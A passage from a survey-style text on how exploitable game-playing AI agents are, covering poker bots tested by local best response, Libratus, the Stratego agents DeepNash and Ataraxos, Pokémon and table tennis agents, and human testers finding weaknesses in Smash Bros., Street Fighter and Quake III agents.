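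In limit hold'em, where the bet sizes are fixed, CFR comes very close to an equilibrium. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* that a perfect opponent would win less than 1 mBB/h against their program Cepheus. No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips, is far too large to solve this way. The version used in the annual computer competition has over $10^{160}$ decision points.

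Developers of no-limit programs therefore used to run CFR on a simplified game. They grouped hands of similar strength and allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. During a real hand, the program looked up the group its cards belonged to and treated the opponent's bet as the closest allowed size.

### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), a way to test poker bots that takes little computation. LBR plays ordinary hands against a bot whose strategy is fixed, but it can look up how often the bot would take each action with any cards.

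LBR begins by giving equal probability to every hand the bot could hold, which is any of the 1,326 two-card hands that doesn't include a card LBR can see. After each of the bot's actions, LBR multiplies each hand's probability by how often the bot takes that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For example, if the bot could hold only two hands, both equally likely, and it bets 80% of the time with one and 20% with the other, then after a bet their probabilities are 80% and 20%.

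LBR then chooses its own action by assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. If it faces no bet, the value of betting $a$ chips is

$$U(a) = f \cdot P + (1 - f)\left[w(P + a) - (1 - w)a\right]$$

where $P$ is the pot, $f$ is the chance that the bot folds, and $w$ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands with which the bot would not fold. With 100 chips in the pot, suppose that a bet of 100 makes the bot fold half the time, and that LBR wins 35% of the remaining hands. The bet is worth 50 + 0.5 × (70 − 65), or 52.5 chips. If LBR wins 45% of the time against all the bot's hands, checking (not betting) is worth only 45 chips, so LBR bets.

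LBR's winnings, like a trained adversary's, are only a lower bound on what the bot could lose. The table gives LBR's winnings in mBB/h for each set of actions Lisý and Bowling allowed it. "Four actions" means folding, calling, betting the size of the pot or betting everything. In the last two columns, LBR never bet or folded in the first two betting rounds.

| Bot | Fold and call only | Four actions | 56 bet sizes |
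|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Bot with no grouping of cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 computer competition, where no match between the top three was decided by more than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). Against local best response (LBR), a method for exploiting a bot's strategy, each of the first four bots lost more than four times as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. Act1 lost less to LBR than Slumbot did, but it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. A ranking based on games between bots would not have shown how exploitable they were.

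Grouping the cards seems to have caused most of the losses. A bot that treats different hands as the same will sometimes put in a lot of money with a hand that doesn't justify it, while LBR uses the exact cards. LBR won heavily with just two bet sizes, both of which were almost certainly in the bots' tables, so the bots' handling of unfamiliar bets can't explain most of the losses.

The last bot in the table distinguished every hand but covered only the four actions. LBR lost 536 mBB/h to it when restricted to those actions, but won 2,403 mBB/h when it could use other bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling also calculated a full best response within the four actions, which won 90 mBB/h, so LBR's loss didn't show that the bot was unbeatable within them. LBR looks only one action ahead and can miss a weakness completely.

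### Claudico and Libratus

Professionals can't see a bot's probabilities, so they have to infer its habits from play. Claudico, a no-limit poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four leading two-player specialists in Pittsburgh in 2015. Together they beat it by about 92 mBB/h, a margin just short of statistical significance at the 95% level.

In January 2017 the same university's Libratus beat four professionals by about 147 mBB/h over 120,000 hands. Two of them, Dong Kim and Jason Les, had also played Claudico.

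| Agent | Player | Hands | Player's result, mBB/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | Bjorn Li | 20,000 | +265 |
| Claudico | Doug Polk | 20,000 | +107 |
| Claudico | Dong Kim | 20,000 | +35 |
| Claudico | Jason Les | 20,000 | −40 |
| Libratus | Dong Kim | 30,000 | −29 |
| Libratus | Daniel McAulay | 30,000 | −93 |
| Libratus | Jimmy Chou | 30,000 | −174 |
| Libratus | Jason Les | 30,000 | −293 |

Many players considered Polk the best two-player specialist in the world, but Li won more than twice as much. Kim did better than Les against both programs. These differences are only weak evidence about individual skill, because luck has a large effect even over 20,000 hands.

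Lisý and Bowling didn't test Claudico, but it used the same general approach as the bots they tested. If it was about as exploitable as those bots, some of the world's best players won only about 3% of what they could have won against it. Sam Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, described one of its weaknesses in *Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold'em Competition* (2016). When an opponent bet an amount that wasn't in its strategy table, Claudico substituted a similar bet and could then misjudge how much was in the pot.

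The professionals looked for this kind of weakness in Libratus too, comparing notes in the evenings and trying unusual bet sizes. Libratus was better equipped for this than Claudico. It started each hand from a table computed with CFR, but in the later betting rounds it calculated a new, more detailed strategy that took the opponent's exact bet into account (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, 2018).

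Overnight, another part of the program improved the table for the early rounds. It picked bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the table, computed how to respond to them, and added those responses to the table. It did not try to model the individual professionals or exploit their mistakes. Chou said that any weakness the players found was gone the next day.

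Libratus therefore changed during the match. The professionals played far more hands against it than Lee Sedol played games against AlphaGo, but they couldn't keep using a weakness once they had found it. Their loss shows that Libratus was stronger than they were under these conditions, but not how they would have done after 120,000 hands against the version that played on the first day.

### DeepStack and learned best responses

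DeepStack computes its strategy during play instead of storing one for the whole game. At each decision it runs CFR on the next part of the hand and uses a neural network to estimate the value of later positions. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that, of the eleven professionals who completed 3,000 hands, the agent beat ten by a statistically significant margin. It also led against the eleventh, but by too little to rule out luck.

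LBR lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mBB/h in every setting the researchers tried, including one with 56 bet sizes. DeepStack clearly avoided the large errors that made the older bots easy to exploit. But LBR also lost by 536 mBB/h to the bot with four actions, which a better opponent could beat, so LBR's losses to DeepStack don't put an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability.

A trained adversary can plan further ahead than LBR. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues train one much as Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary, with a neural network and a search that uses the target's own move probabilities. In games with hidden information, the search also samples what the target might be holding. The method works in any game where researchers can query the target. In Go, the adversary won about 90% of its games against an AlphaZero-style program playing without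 search and 65% when the program searched with 800 simulations per move. Unlike LBR, the method doesn't need a rule of thumb for the rest of the game, but the adversary may fall far short of a best response if training goes badly.

### DeepNash

Stratego hides much more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board, including a Flag, some Bombs, and soldiers of different ranks. When one piece attacks another, the players reveal those two pieces, and the lower-ranked soldier usually leaves the board. Capturing the Flag wins the game. The pieces can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways, so a program can't track the probability of each arrangement as LBR does with poker hands.

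DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego through a form of self-play designed to settle near an equilibrium. It varied its starting arrangements and moves so that opponents couldn't learn to predict them. Google DeepMind (2022) reports an 84% win rate against expert players on the website Gravon and a place in the site's all-time top three.

These games were a weak test of exploitability. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. Those opponents had no reason to look for a weakness or to try the same idea twice. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Pim Niemeijer, which suggests that rank among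 humans mattered against this agent.

### How Ataraxos learns and searches

Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger Stratego agent, Ataraxos. One neural network arranges its pieces and another moves them. Both learned from about 160 million self-play games, starting with no knowledge of strategy. Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while the researchers estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

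In games with hidden information, plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies. Ataraxos's training reduces this by pulling the strategy towards random play and limiting how much it can change at each step. Both the pull and the allowed change start large and shrink over time. When the researchers reduced the pull too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, it stopped learning, and it often became easy to exploit.

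A further network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network and plays out 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long. It then chooses move $m$ with a probability proportional to

$$\left[e^{q(m)}\,\rho(m)^{0.002}\,\pi(m)^{0.02}\right]^{1/0.022}$$

where $q(m)$ is the move's estimated value on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, $\rho(m)$ is its probability under random play, and $\pi(m)$ is the probability that the move network gives it. If two moves differ only in value, and one is better by 0.05, Ataraxos plays the better one about 91% of the time relative to the other. With a gap of 0.01, it does so only 61% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict when a choice is close, but rarely makes a clearly worse move for the sake of variety.

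The search needs the last factor. Without it, Ataraxos's rating against a reference program fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it reached with no search at all. The search had found moves that worked only against the peculiarities of its own network. (The researchers warn that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego, since the amount of randomness in good play can make differences in strength look smaller than the formula predicts.)

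### Niemeijer's twenty games

Niemeijer has won four world championships and has ranked first in the world for more than 600 weeks. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), he played Ataraxos in July 2025, and the paper appeared in *Nature* in October 2026.

The match lasted 20 games over three weeks. The researchers told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could study it between games and reuse any idea that worked. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Counting each draw as half a win, Niemeijer scored 15%.

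This was a much better test than DeepNash's games on Gravon, and the score rules out any reliable winning method that Niemeijer found early and kept using. He could still have improved gradually, since his one win and four draws may have come mostly near the end. The Ataraxos team has published recordings of all 20 games, so Stratego experts could check whether he was getting closer to finding a weakness in the agent's play.

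At the world championship a few weeks later, anyone attending could play Ataraxos. It won 38 of 40 games, a figure that CHIP (2026) repeats. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) gives the record as 39–2, which doesn't match the paper. Sokota and colleagues don't report the visitors' ranks or how many games each played, so the two losses could have been to strong players or lucky ones.

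Players who studied Ataraxos said its movements revealed unusually little about its hidden pieces. It also put valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, and used some bluffs the players considered far too risky. According to Infobae, Gabriele Farina, one of Ataraxos's developers, said that a person may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, but that the agent doesn't overreact or give away its secrets. If so, top players' skill at reading opponents helps them less against it, much as MaNa felt his skill at forcing human mistakes had not helped him against AlphaStar.

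### Fifty-game series in Barrage Stratego

Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces on each side, allows a more direct comparison between human players. Sokota and colleagues trained a separate agent for this variant and tested it against three of the top four players in the world, each a two-time Barrage world champion. All three first played 50 games against the agent without search. Niemeijer then played another 50 against the full version.

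| Player | World rank | Agent | Agent's wins–losses–draws | Player's score, draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niemeijer | 1 | Without search | 26–21–3 | 45% |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | Without search | 36–12–2 | 26% |
| Axel Hangg | 4 | Without search | 29–17–4 | 38% |
| Niemeijer | 1 | With search | 31–14–5 | 33% |

The top-ranked player did best against the agent without search, although the fourth-ranked player did better than the third. Each player played 50 games, so each score has a standard error of about 6 or 7 percentage points. The 19-point gap between Niemeijer and Crot is about twice its own standard error, so it could be real, but three players are too few to establish a trend.

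Niemeijer had an advantage in his second series because both versions arranged their pieces the same way and played in a similar style. He still scored 12 points lower than in the first. That difference is small enough to be luck, but nothing suggests that his first 50 games gave him a reliable exploit.

### The missing exploitability test

Sokota and colleagues don't estimate Ataraxos's exploitability, and they report no best-response calculation or adversary trained against the finished agent. Their evidence about weaknesses comes from games against people, five older Stratego programs, and earlier versions of Ataraxos. Ataraxos beat each of the older programs in at least 97 games out of 100, and later versions generally beat earlier ones, but none of these programs had been trained specifically to beat the final agent.

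Google DeepMind notes that a perfectly unexploitable Stratego player would score at least 50% on average against any opponent. Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, the best player in history, who had 20 games of practice against it, but it could score lower against a best response, the strategy that does best against it. KataGo also beat professionals easily, and people practised against it for about three years before an adversary program found the cyclic attack that beats it. Twenty games against one person are a much weaker search for such a weakness.

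The way Ataraxos estimates hidden pieces may be a weakness. Its network learned from self-play, so it may guess badly when an opponent arranges or moves pieces in a way that Ataraxos never would. The developers tried to reduce this problem by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. In one experiment, they replaced its estimates with ones that assumed random play, and the agent's rating fell by only about 70 points, to 2,148. This suggests bad estimates alone may not weaken the agent much, though the test opponent was a fixed program that wasn't designed to cause them.

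An outside test should be affordable. The code for the main Stratego agent is public, and a full training run takes 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days. The first successful cyclic adversary needed at most 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. For Ataraxos, 14% of the training budget would be little more than $1,000, although an adversary that has to handle hidden pieces might need far more.

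## Pokémon and table tennis: opponents of graded skill

The people who played long series against Ataraxos, the Stratego agent, were all among the top few players in the world, so their results don't show how an ordinary tournament player would do. Researchers in Pokémon and table tennis have tested agents against people with a wider range of skill, which is the most direct way to check whether human skill predicts success against an agent. But most of these agents are weaker than the best humans, so the results are harder to interpret than they look.

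### One Pokémon agent, three levels of opponent

In VGC, the official tournament format for Pokémon, each player brings a team of six creatures, chooses four for each battle and has two on the field at a time. A player with no creatures left loses. Both players give their orders simultaneously each turn, so each has to guess what the other will do. For example, a creature can protect itself, but this wastes its turn if the opponent attacks its partner. Luck also matters, because attacks can miss and their damage varies.

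Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained several agents for this format in *VGC-Bench*. The strongest one first imitated games by people rated 1,200 or higher and then practised against its own past versions. It learned to play only one team and used that team in tests against three people. It won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships, but the researchers don't report how many games the expert played or won.

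The results follow the order of human skill, but the sample is very small. If the intermediate and advanced players had been equally good against the agent, there would be about an 8% chance that all three of its losses came against the advanced player. Each level was also represented by only one person, so the results can't separate the effect of skill level from other differences between the players.

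The researchers heard that the agent was very strong at first but played noticeably worse in certain situations. They write that strong players can adapt and beat it after enough games in a row, which resembles what happened when professionals played ROA-Star. Without game-by-game results, it is unclear how many games this takes or whether weaker players could do the same.

Trained adversaries beat the agents much more thoroughly. Angliss and colleagues trained an exploiter against each of the highest-rated agents that had learned 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. All four exploiters won about 100% of their games after 3 million training steps. Each started as a copy of an agent that only imitated people, and that agent had won 4 of 100 games against the one-team agent. A battle lasts roughly 5 to 20 turns, so 3 million steps is probably well over 100,000 games. Nearly perfect counter-strategies therefore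 exist, but these results don't show that a person could find one.

The choice of agent for the human test may also have mattered. The one-team agent had the highest rating among the programs, at 1,768, yet it lost 83 games out of 100 to an agent rated 1,717 that had trained similarly but without first imitating people. That second agent lost 62–38 to a third, which the one-team agent beat 83–17. Angliss and colleagues found that such cycles faded as the agents learned more teams.

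### Pokémon agents on the public ladder

Other agents have played people on Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator with a public ladder. In *PokeLLMon* (2024), an agent that uses a general-purpose language model to choose its moves won 51 of 105 ladder games. The matchmaker gives most players opponents they beat about half the time, so an agent of almost any skill level could have this record. A rating is more informative, and *PokéChamp* (2025) projects one of 1,300 to 1,500 for another language-model agent, somewhere between the top 30% and the top 10% of players.

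Metamon, the agent in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025), learned from records of human games and from self-play. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues extended it in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2026) and report that their best versions can compete with top human players on the ladder but are not superhuman. They also ran a competition with more than 100 teams, using a separate server so that the programs would not disturb human players. There seems to be no published account of how highly ranked people beat any of these agents.

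*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) gives more detail about a VGC agent that works somewhat like the poker program DeepStack, using CFR to choose its actions and a neural network to evaluate later positions. In its two main ladder runs, the agent won 89 best-of-three sets and lost 61 against people with an average rating of about 1,320. Under the Elo formula, that win rate puts it about 65 points above its opponents, consistent with its usual ladder rating of 1,350 to 1,400.

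The ladder opponents didn't know they were playing a program, but in a best-of-three they could still learn its habits. They don't seem to have done so. Over three ladder runs, the agent won 53% of first games, 51% of second games and 62% of third games. (Players reach a third game only after splitting the first two, so the three figures don't describe quite the same opponents.)

Two games give a player little time to find a weakness. Yu later let people knowingly challenge the agent, and two of them played it often. Against one, the agent won 27 of the first 36 games and 21 of the last 36. Against the other, it won 10 of the first 17 and 12 of the last 17. The drop against the first player is only about one and a half standard errors, and Yu concludes that the data neither show nor rule out adaptation.

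Yu also tested the agent against a version of local best response, the method that exposed the weaknesses of older poker bots. At each turn, this opponent could see the agent's move probabilities and which creatures it was holding back, and it chose the best reply. For comparison, Yu replaced CFR with a search that doesn't look for an equilibrium. The two versions were about equally strong, with the replacement winning 51.7% of 2,048 games between them. Their results against the informed opponent were very different:

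| How the agent chose its moves | Informed opponent's win rate against CFR | Informed opponent's win rate against the other search |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with the calculated probabilities | 50% | 84% |
| At random, but favouring the likelier moves, as on the ladder | 52% | 73% |
| Always the likeliest move | 78% | 75% |

Two agents can therefore be equally strong in ordinary play while one is far easier to exploit. The 50% in the first row is encouraging for CFR, but the agent may still have weaknesses, because the informed opponent relied on the agent's own estimates of who was winning and so could not exploit errors in them. Yu found that the network is persistently too optimistic early in the game, and KataGo's trouble with rings was also an error in evaluating positions.

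Skill at surprising people may help less against such an agent. Yu had the agent play 32 teams against each other, controlling both sides. A team that had recently won a major tournament finished last, winning 25% of its games. Yu thinks the team wins by defying human expectations, which the agent doesn't share. It's also possible that the agent played the team badly.

### A robot and a table tennis coach

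Google DeepMind's table tennis robot had many more human opponents than the VGC-Bench agent, and its researchers graded them more carefully. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) had 59 volunteers play a professional coach, who rated each of them as beginner, intermediate, advanced or advanced+. The coach co-wrote the paper but did not see the volunteers' questionnaire answers about their experience, and those answers agreed well with the ratings.

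The robot is an arm on rails that learned its strokes in simulation, starting from the positions, speeds and spins of balls that people had hit. Twenty-nine of the volunteers came back to play it. Each played three games, even if one side had already won two. The robot couldn't serve, so the human always served, and neither side could score until the robot had returned the serve.

| Human level | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
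|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and advanced+ | 0% | 34% |

The robot won 13 of the 29 matches, which fits groups of 7 beginners, 11 intermediate players and 11 stronger ones. It won the first game of every match against beginners and intermediate players, so an intermediate player had to win both remaining games to win the match. About five did.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that people needed the first game to get used to an unfamiliar paddle and to the robot, which some found loud and intimidating. By the second game, the more skilled intermediate players had also found weak points. The robot's results improved again in the third game. It kept statistics on each opponent and changed how often it used each stroke, so it was not a completely fixed opponent.

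The robot's main weakness was underspin, the backward spin from a chopping stroke. It returned only about half of the balls with some underspin and almost none with heavy underspin. It still returned 60% of topspin balls spinning about 13 times a second. To protect the equipment, a fixed rule kept the paddle away from the table, which made low balls hard to reach.

After each game, the researchers asked players about their strategy. In the first game, most had no particular plan or were testing what the robot could do. Players who mentioned underspin after the second or third game were more likely to have won, and also tended to be more skilled. Beginners usually described simpler plans, such as alternating between the robot's forehand and backhand. Some intermediate players noticed a weakness but couldn't hit the shots needed to exploit it. These answers are some of the clearest evidence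 that finding a weakness and exploiting it can both depend on skill. But better players would have won more often anyway, so the survey can't show how many matches underspin decided.

Serving exposed the same weakness. In a separate study with five people, where the human could score directly from a serve, the robot beat the beginner but lost to both intermediate players, the advanced player and the advanced+ player. In earlier tests, it had recognised only 40% of underspin serves and treated the rest as topspin.

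### Ordinary strength or skill at exploiting?

An intermediate human would probably get results similar to the robot's, beating beginners, splitting matches with other intermediate players and losing to advanced ones. The robot's results by level therefore may not be strong evidence that human rank predicts success against learned agents. The table uses the Elo formula to show how much of this pattern can come from ordinary strength. It gives a person's chance of winning against two invented agents with no special weaknesses.

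| Person's rating | Against an agent rated 1,600 | Against an agent rated 2,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 91% | 1% |

Against the weaker agent, the chance of winning rises from 9% to 91% across the three people without any of them using an exploit. Against the stronger one, all three lose nearly every game, so a person who wins half the time has almost certainly found an exploit. Kellin Pelrine's 14 wins over a KataGo bot are therefore much better evidence of exploiting than an advanced player's win over the table tennis robot. Professionals' wins over ROA-Star also need not mean they found an exploit, since it lost nearly half its games to them but none to amateurs.

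To measure skill at exploiting the agent, researchers would have to compare each person's results against it with their results against people of about the same strength as the agent. If a 2,000-rated player wins 91% against both, the agent has shown no special weakness to that player. But if a 1,200-rated player wins 9% against such people and 60% against the agent, the player's rating doesn't explain the extra wins. D'Ambrosio and colleagues had skill ratings and strategy reports for every player, but three games each are too few for this comparison, and VGC-Bench had even less data.

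### Sony's Ace

Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony's AI division, can serve and plays well enough to test people much nearer the top. In April 2025, it faced five elite players and two professionals under international rules with licensed umpires, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*. The elite players had played for more than ten years and trained about 20 hours a week, according to heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. Ace won three of its five matches against them and lost both matches against the professionals, winning one game across the two, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. In December 2025, it beat two elite players and one of two professionals, as Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* reports.

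Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) covers matches against eight more professionals between February and April 2026. Men and women have separate world rankings, so a man and a woman who are both ranked 99th may not be equally strong.

| Player | Ranking list | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | Women | 5 | 21 April | 100% |
| Kihara | Women | 13 | 25 March | 100% |
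| Shiomi | Women | 32 | 26 February | 75% |
| Shiomi | Women | 32 | 18 March | 100% |
| Nagao | Women | 195 | 17 February | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men | 99 | 25 March | 33% |
| Okano | Men | 179 | 18 March | 100% |
| Igarashi | Men | 211 | 25 March | 50% |
| Ono | Men | 296 | 4 March | 0% |

Within each list, players with better rankings did not clearly get better results. Ono was the only player to win every match, and his best ranking was the lowest of the four men's. But each person played only a few matches, and some of the best rankings date from 2017 or 2018. Several of the matches, including Ono's, were internal tests without outside umpires.

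The men did better than the women overall, which fits the view of Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the women's team event. She thought Ace could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defence. The professionals also put much more spin on the ball than Ace could, according to Sony's measurements. But Sony doesn't report which shots won the professionals their points, so it is unclear whether anyone found a weakness like the DeepMind robot's trouble with underspin.

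Hirano said she finds human opponents' weaknesses partly by reading their emotions. When she is ahead, for example, she may attack more to discourage the opponent further. None of this worked on Ace, and she had no idea what it was thinking. Ace also varied its aim and spin to be less predictable.

All eight professionals were new to Ace, so the table mostly shows their results before they had time to study it. Sony also retrained Ace on shots from earlier matches, including some against professionals, which gave it practice against the kind of play that had troubled it. Shiomi, the only one of the eight to play on two dates, won a quarter of her matches in February and none in March, but Sony doesn't say whether it changed Ace in between.

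## Fighting games, Quake III and Diplomacy: players set to find a weakness

The professionals who played Sony's table tennis robot in 2026 had almost no time to study it. People had more freedom to experiment with learned agents in Super Smash Bros. Melee, Street Fighter II, Quake III and Diplomacy, and in three of these games researchers set out to find weaknesses. The agents did not learn during these tests.

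### Crouching at the edge in Smash Bros.

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game from 2001 in which players try to knock each other off a stage. Each hit adds damage, which makes a character fly further when hit again. The first player to score four knockouts wins a tournament game.

In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained an agent to play one character, Captain Falcon, against the same character on a single stage. The agent learned by playing older versions of itself. After two weeks of training, the researchers took a copy to two major tournaments, where it did better than every professional who agreed to play it.

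| Ranking | Player | Knockouts, agent–player | Player's share of knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | S2J | 4–2 | 33% |
| 31 | Zhu | 4–1 | 20% |
| 41 | Gravy | 8–5 | 38% |
| 49 | Crush | 3–2 | 40% |
| 50 | Mafia | 4–3 | 43% |
| 51 | Slox | 6–4 | 40% |
| 59 | Redd | 12–8 | 40% |
| 61 | Darkrain | 12–5 | 29% |
| 64 | Smuckers | 8–5 | 38% |
| 70 | Kage | 4–1 | 20% |

The five higher-ranked players scored 36% of the knockouts in their games, and the five lower-ranked players scored 35%. Rank made no visible difference among these ten players, though the standard error of that comparison is about 10 percentage points. The table understates the agent's dominance because it counts knockouts rather than games. If the agent scored each knockout with a probability of 64%, its average over all ten players, it would win about 79% of games played to four.

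Speed probably accounts for part of this. The agent reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people take more than 200. Captain Falcon is a poor character for exploiting fast reactions, since many of his attacks take about a quarter of a second to land. But the performance of agents trained with longer reaction delays dropped sharply at around 6 to 10 game frames.

One player found a way to win that needed no speed. When the player crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent did not attack, behaved strangely and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues don't name the player, but Quartz's *A Super Smash Bros-playing AI has taught itself how to stomp* says it was a professional. Neither account gives how many times the trick worked. Quartz also reports that no professional could beat the agent consistently, so the player may have found the trick late, or it may have worked only some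 of the time.

Firoiu and colleagues suspect that the agent had never faced such an opponent, because it had trained only against old copies of itself. Copies trained to win were unlikely to crouch at the edge and wait. The 2017 Dota 2 bot apparently lost for the same reason when visitors lured its creeps away. Both tactics were simple and would do little against a person, who would just walk over and attack.

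A learned agent in the same study found a similar trick against the game's hand-written computer opponent. It moved to the edge of the stage and let the opponent start a two-hit attack. The first hit landed, the second missed, and the opponent's momentum carried it off the stage. Finding this trick took many attempts against an opponent that always responded the same way, but no general skill at Melee.

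A single network had coped badly with several characters, so the researchers trained six networks against one another, each playing a different character. These no longer behaved strangely, which the researchers suspect was because they had trained against different opponents. The researchers then trained new networks against the six, which were kept fixed. None of the new networks found an easy trick for beating them, and the researchers "tentatively" declared the weakness resolved. This is fairly weak evidence, because the new networks were trained to play well against six opponents, whereas a dedicated adversary would attack just one. A person had also found the original trick, and the paper doesn't report a second round of games against professionals.

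*Project Nabla* (2022) cites Firoiu's later work on a Melee agent called Philip, and trained its own Melee agents both on recorded games of tournament players and by self-play. The recorded games add styles of play that self-play may never produce, but they would help with a trick like crouching at the edge only if somebody had already used it in one of them.

### Blocking and low kicks in Street Fighter

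In Street Fighter II, two characters fight to wear down each other's health. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained agents for this game by five methods, with the character Ryu on both sides. The agents saw the same screen as a human player, but they could perform a special move with a single command, whereas a person has to enter a sequence of buttons.

The researchers then looked for weaknesses by playing the agents or having others play them. The agents had learned some sound habits, such as defending when attacked. But people could still beat them "rather consistently" with simple strategies, such as staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. Li and colleagues don't report how many people played, how good they were or what share of games they won.

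These players won by repeating a simple pattern. The pattern may not have been an exploit, because the agents were not especially strong. The game's built-in computer opponent, rated 1,395 on the left side of the screen and 1,541 on the right, could beat most of the best trained agents. Patient blocking and well-timed kicks are also reasonable play against people, and a decent human player might have beaten these agents in many other ways.

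Li and colleagues also trained an exploiter, a program meant to beat the highest-rated agent from each method. The exploiter learned by trial and error until it stopped improving, while the agent stayed fixed. The table gives results for four of the methods, with separate figures for agents playing on the left and right.

| How the agent trained | Agent's rating, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
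|---|---|---|
| League training, as for AlphaStar | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Repeated best responses to an equilibrium mixture of earlier agents | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |

On the left side, the league agent's rating was 420 points above that of the agent in the second row, so an ordinary opponent would have found it much harder to beat, but the exploiters beat the two almost equally often. This league was far smaller than AlphaStar's, with one main agent and three exploiters for each side, so the result doesn't show that league training fails in general.

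People and trained programs both found ways to beat agents in this study, but the results don't show which were better at it. The programs' win rates are precise and cover every method, while the human result is a short description without numbers. The programs also had as many games as they needed to learn, and nobody recorded how long the people took. The programs' near-perfect scores resemble those of the trained adversaries in Pokémon.

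### Games testers against the Quake III agents

Quake III Arena is a first-person shooter. In its capture-the-flag mode, each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. A team can score only while its own flag is at its base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base after a short delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

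Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together in two-against-two games. Each game used a newly generated map, so the agents could not memorise a layout. They learned from screen pixels and the game's points for events such as picking up a flag.

Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in tournaments alongside the agents. They didn't know which players were agents and weren't allowed to talk to one another. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate. The researchers classed the most successful fifth of the people as strong players and found that the agents were well above that level too. But they chose this group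 using the tournament's own results, so the comparison doesn't show whether a player's earlier rank would have predicted success against the agents.

They ran a separate study to see whether "human ingenuity, adaptivity and teamwork" could find an exploit. Two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents and could talk freely. Games testers are paid to find faults in software, which is a different skill from winning matches, and the paper gives no player ranking for either tester. It names Amir Sadik and Sarah York as participants. Sadik had co-written the description of DeepMind Lab, the modified version of Quake III used in the study, so at least one of the testers probably knew the game's software unusually well.

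At first the testers always played on one complicated map, which the agents had not seen in training. They spent early games watching where the agents went and drew maps of their preferred routes. They then planned flag captures that avoided those routes, and communicated precisely to coordinate their movements. After six hours of practice and experiment, they were winning consistently.

In a second test, the map changed every game, as it had in the agents' training. The testers won only 25% of these games and drew 6.3%. By then they had practised for a total of 12 hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind Gets Software Agents to Work Together*. The paper's main text includes only this second result. The consistent wins on the fixed map are in the supplement, so the main text alone makes the agents seem much harder to exploit than they were.

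The agents were frozen in both tests, but the testers could reuse more of their knowledge on the fixed map, where a route they had charted in one game was still useful in the next. On a new map, they had to work out the agents' routes from scratch during a five-minute game. The testers had apparently learned this pair of agents' habits on the fixed map rather than a general weakness.

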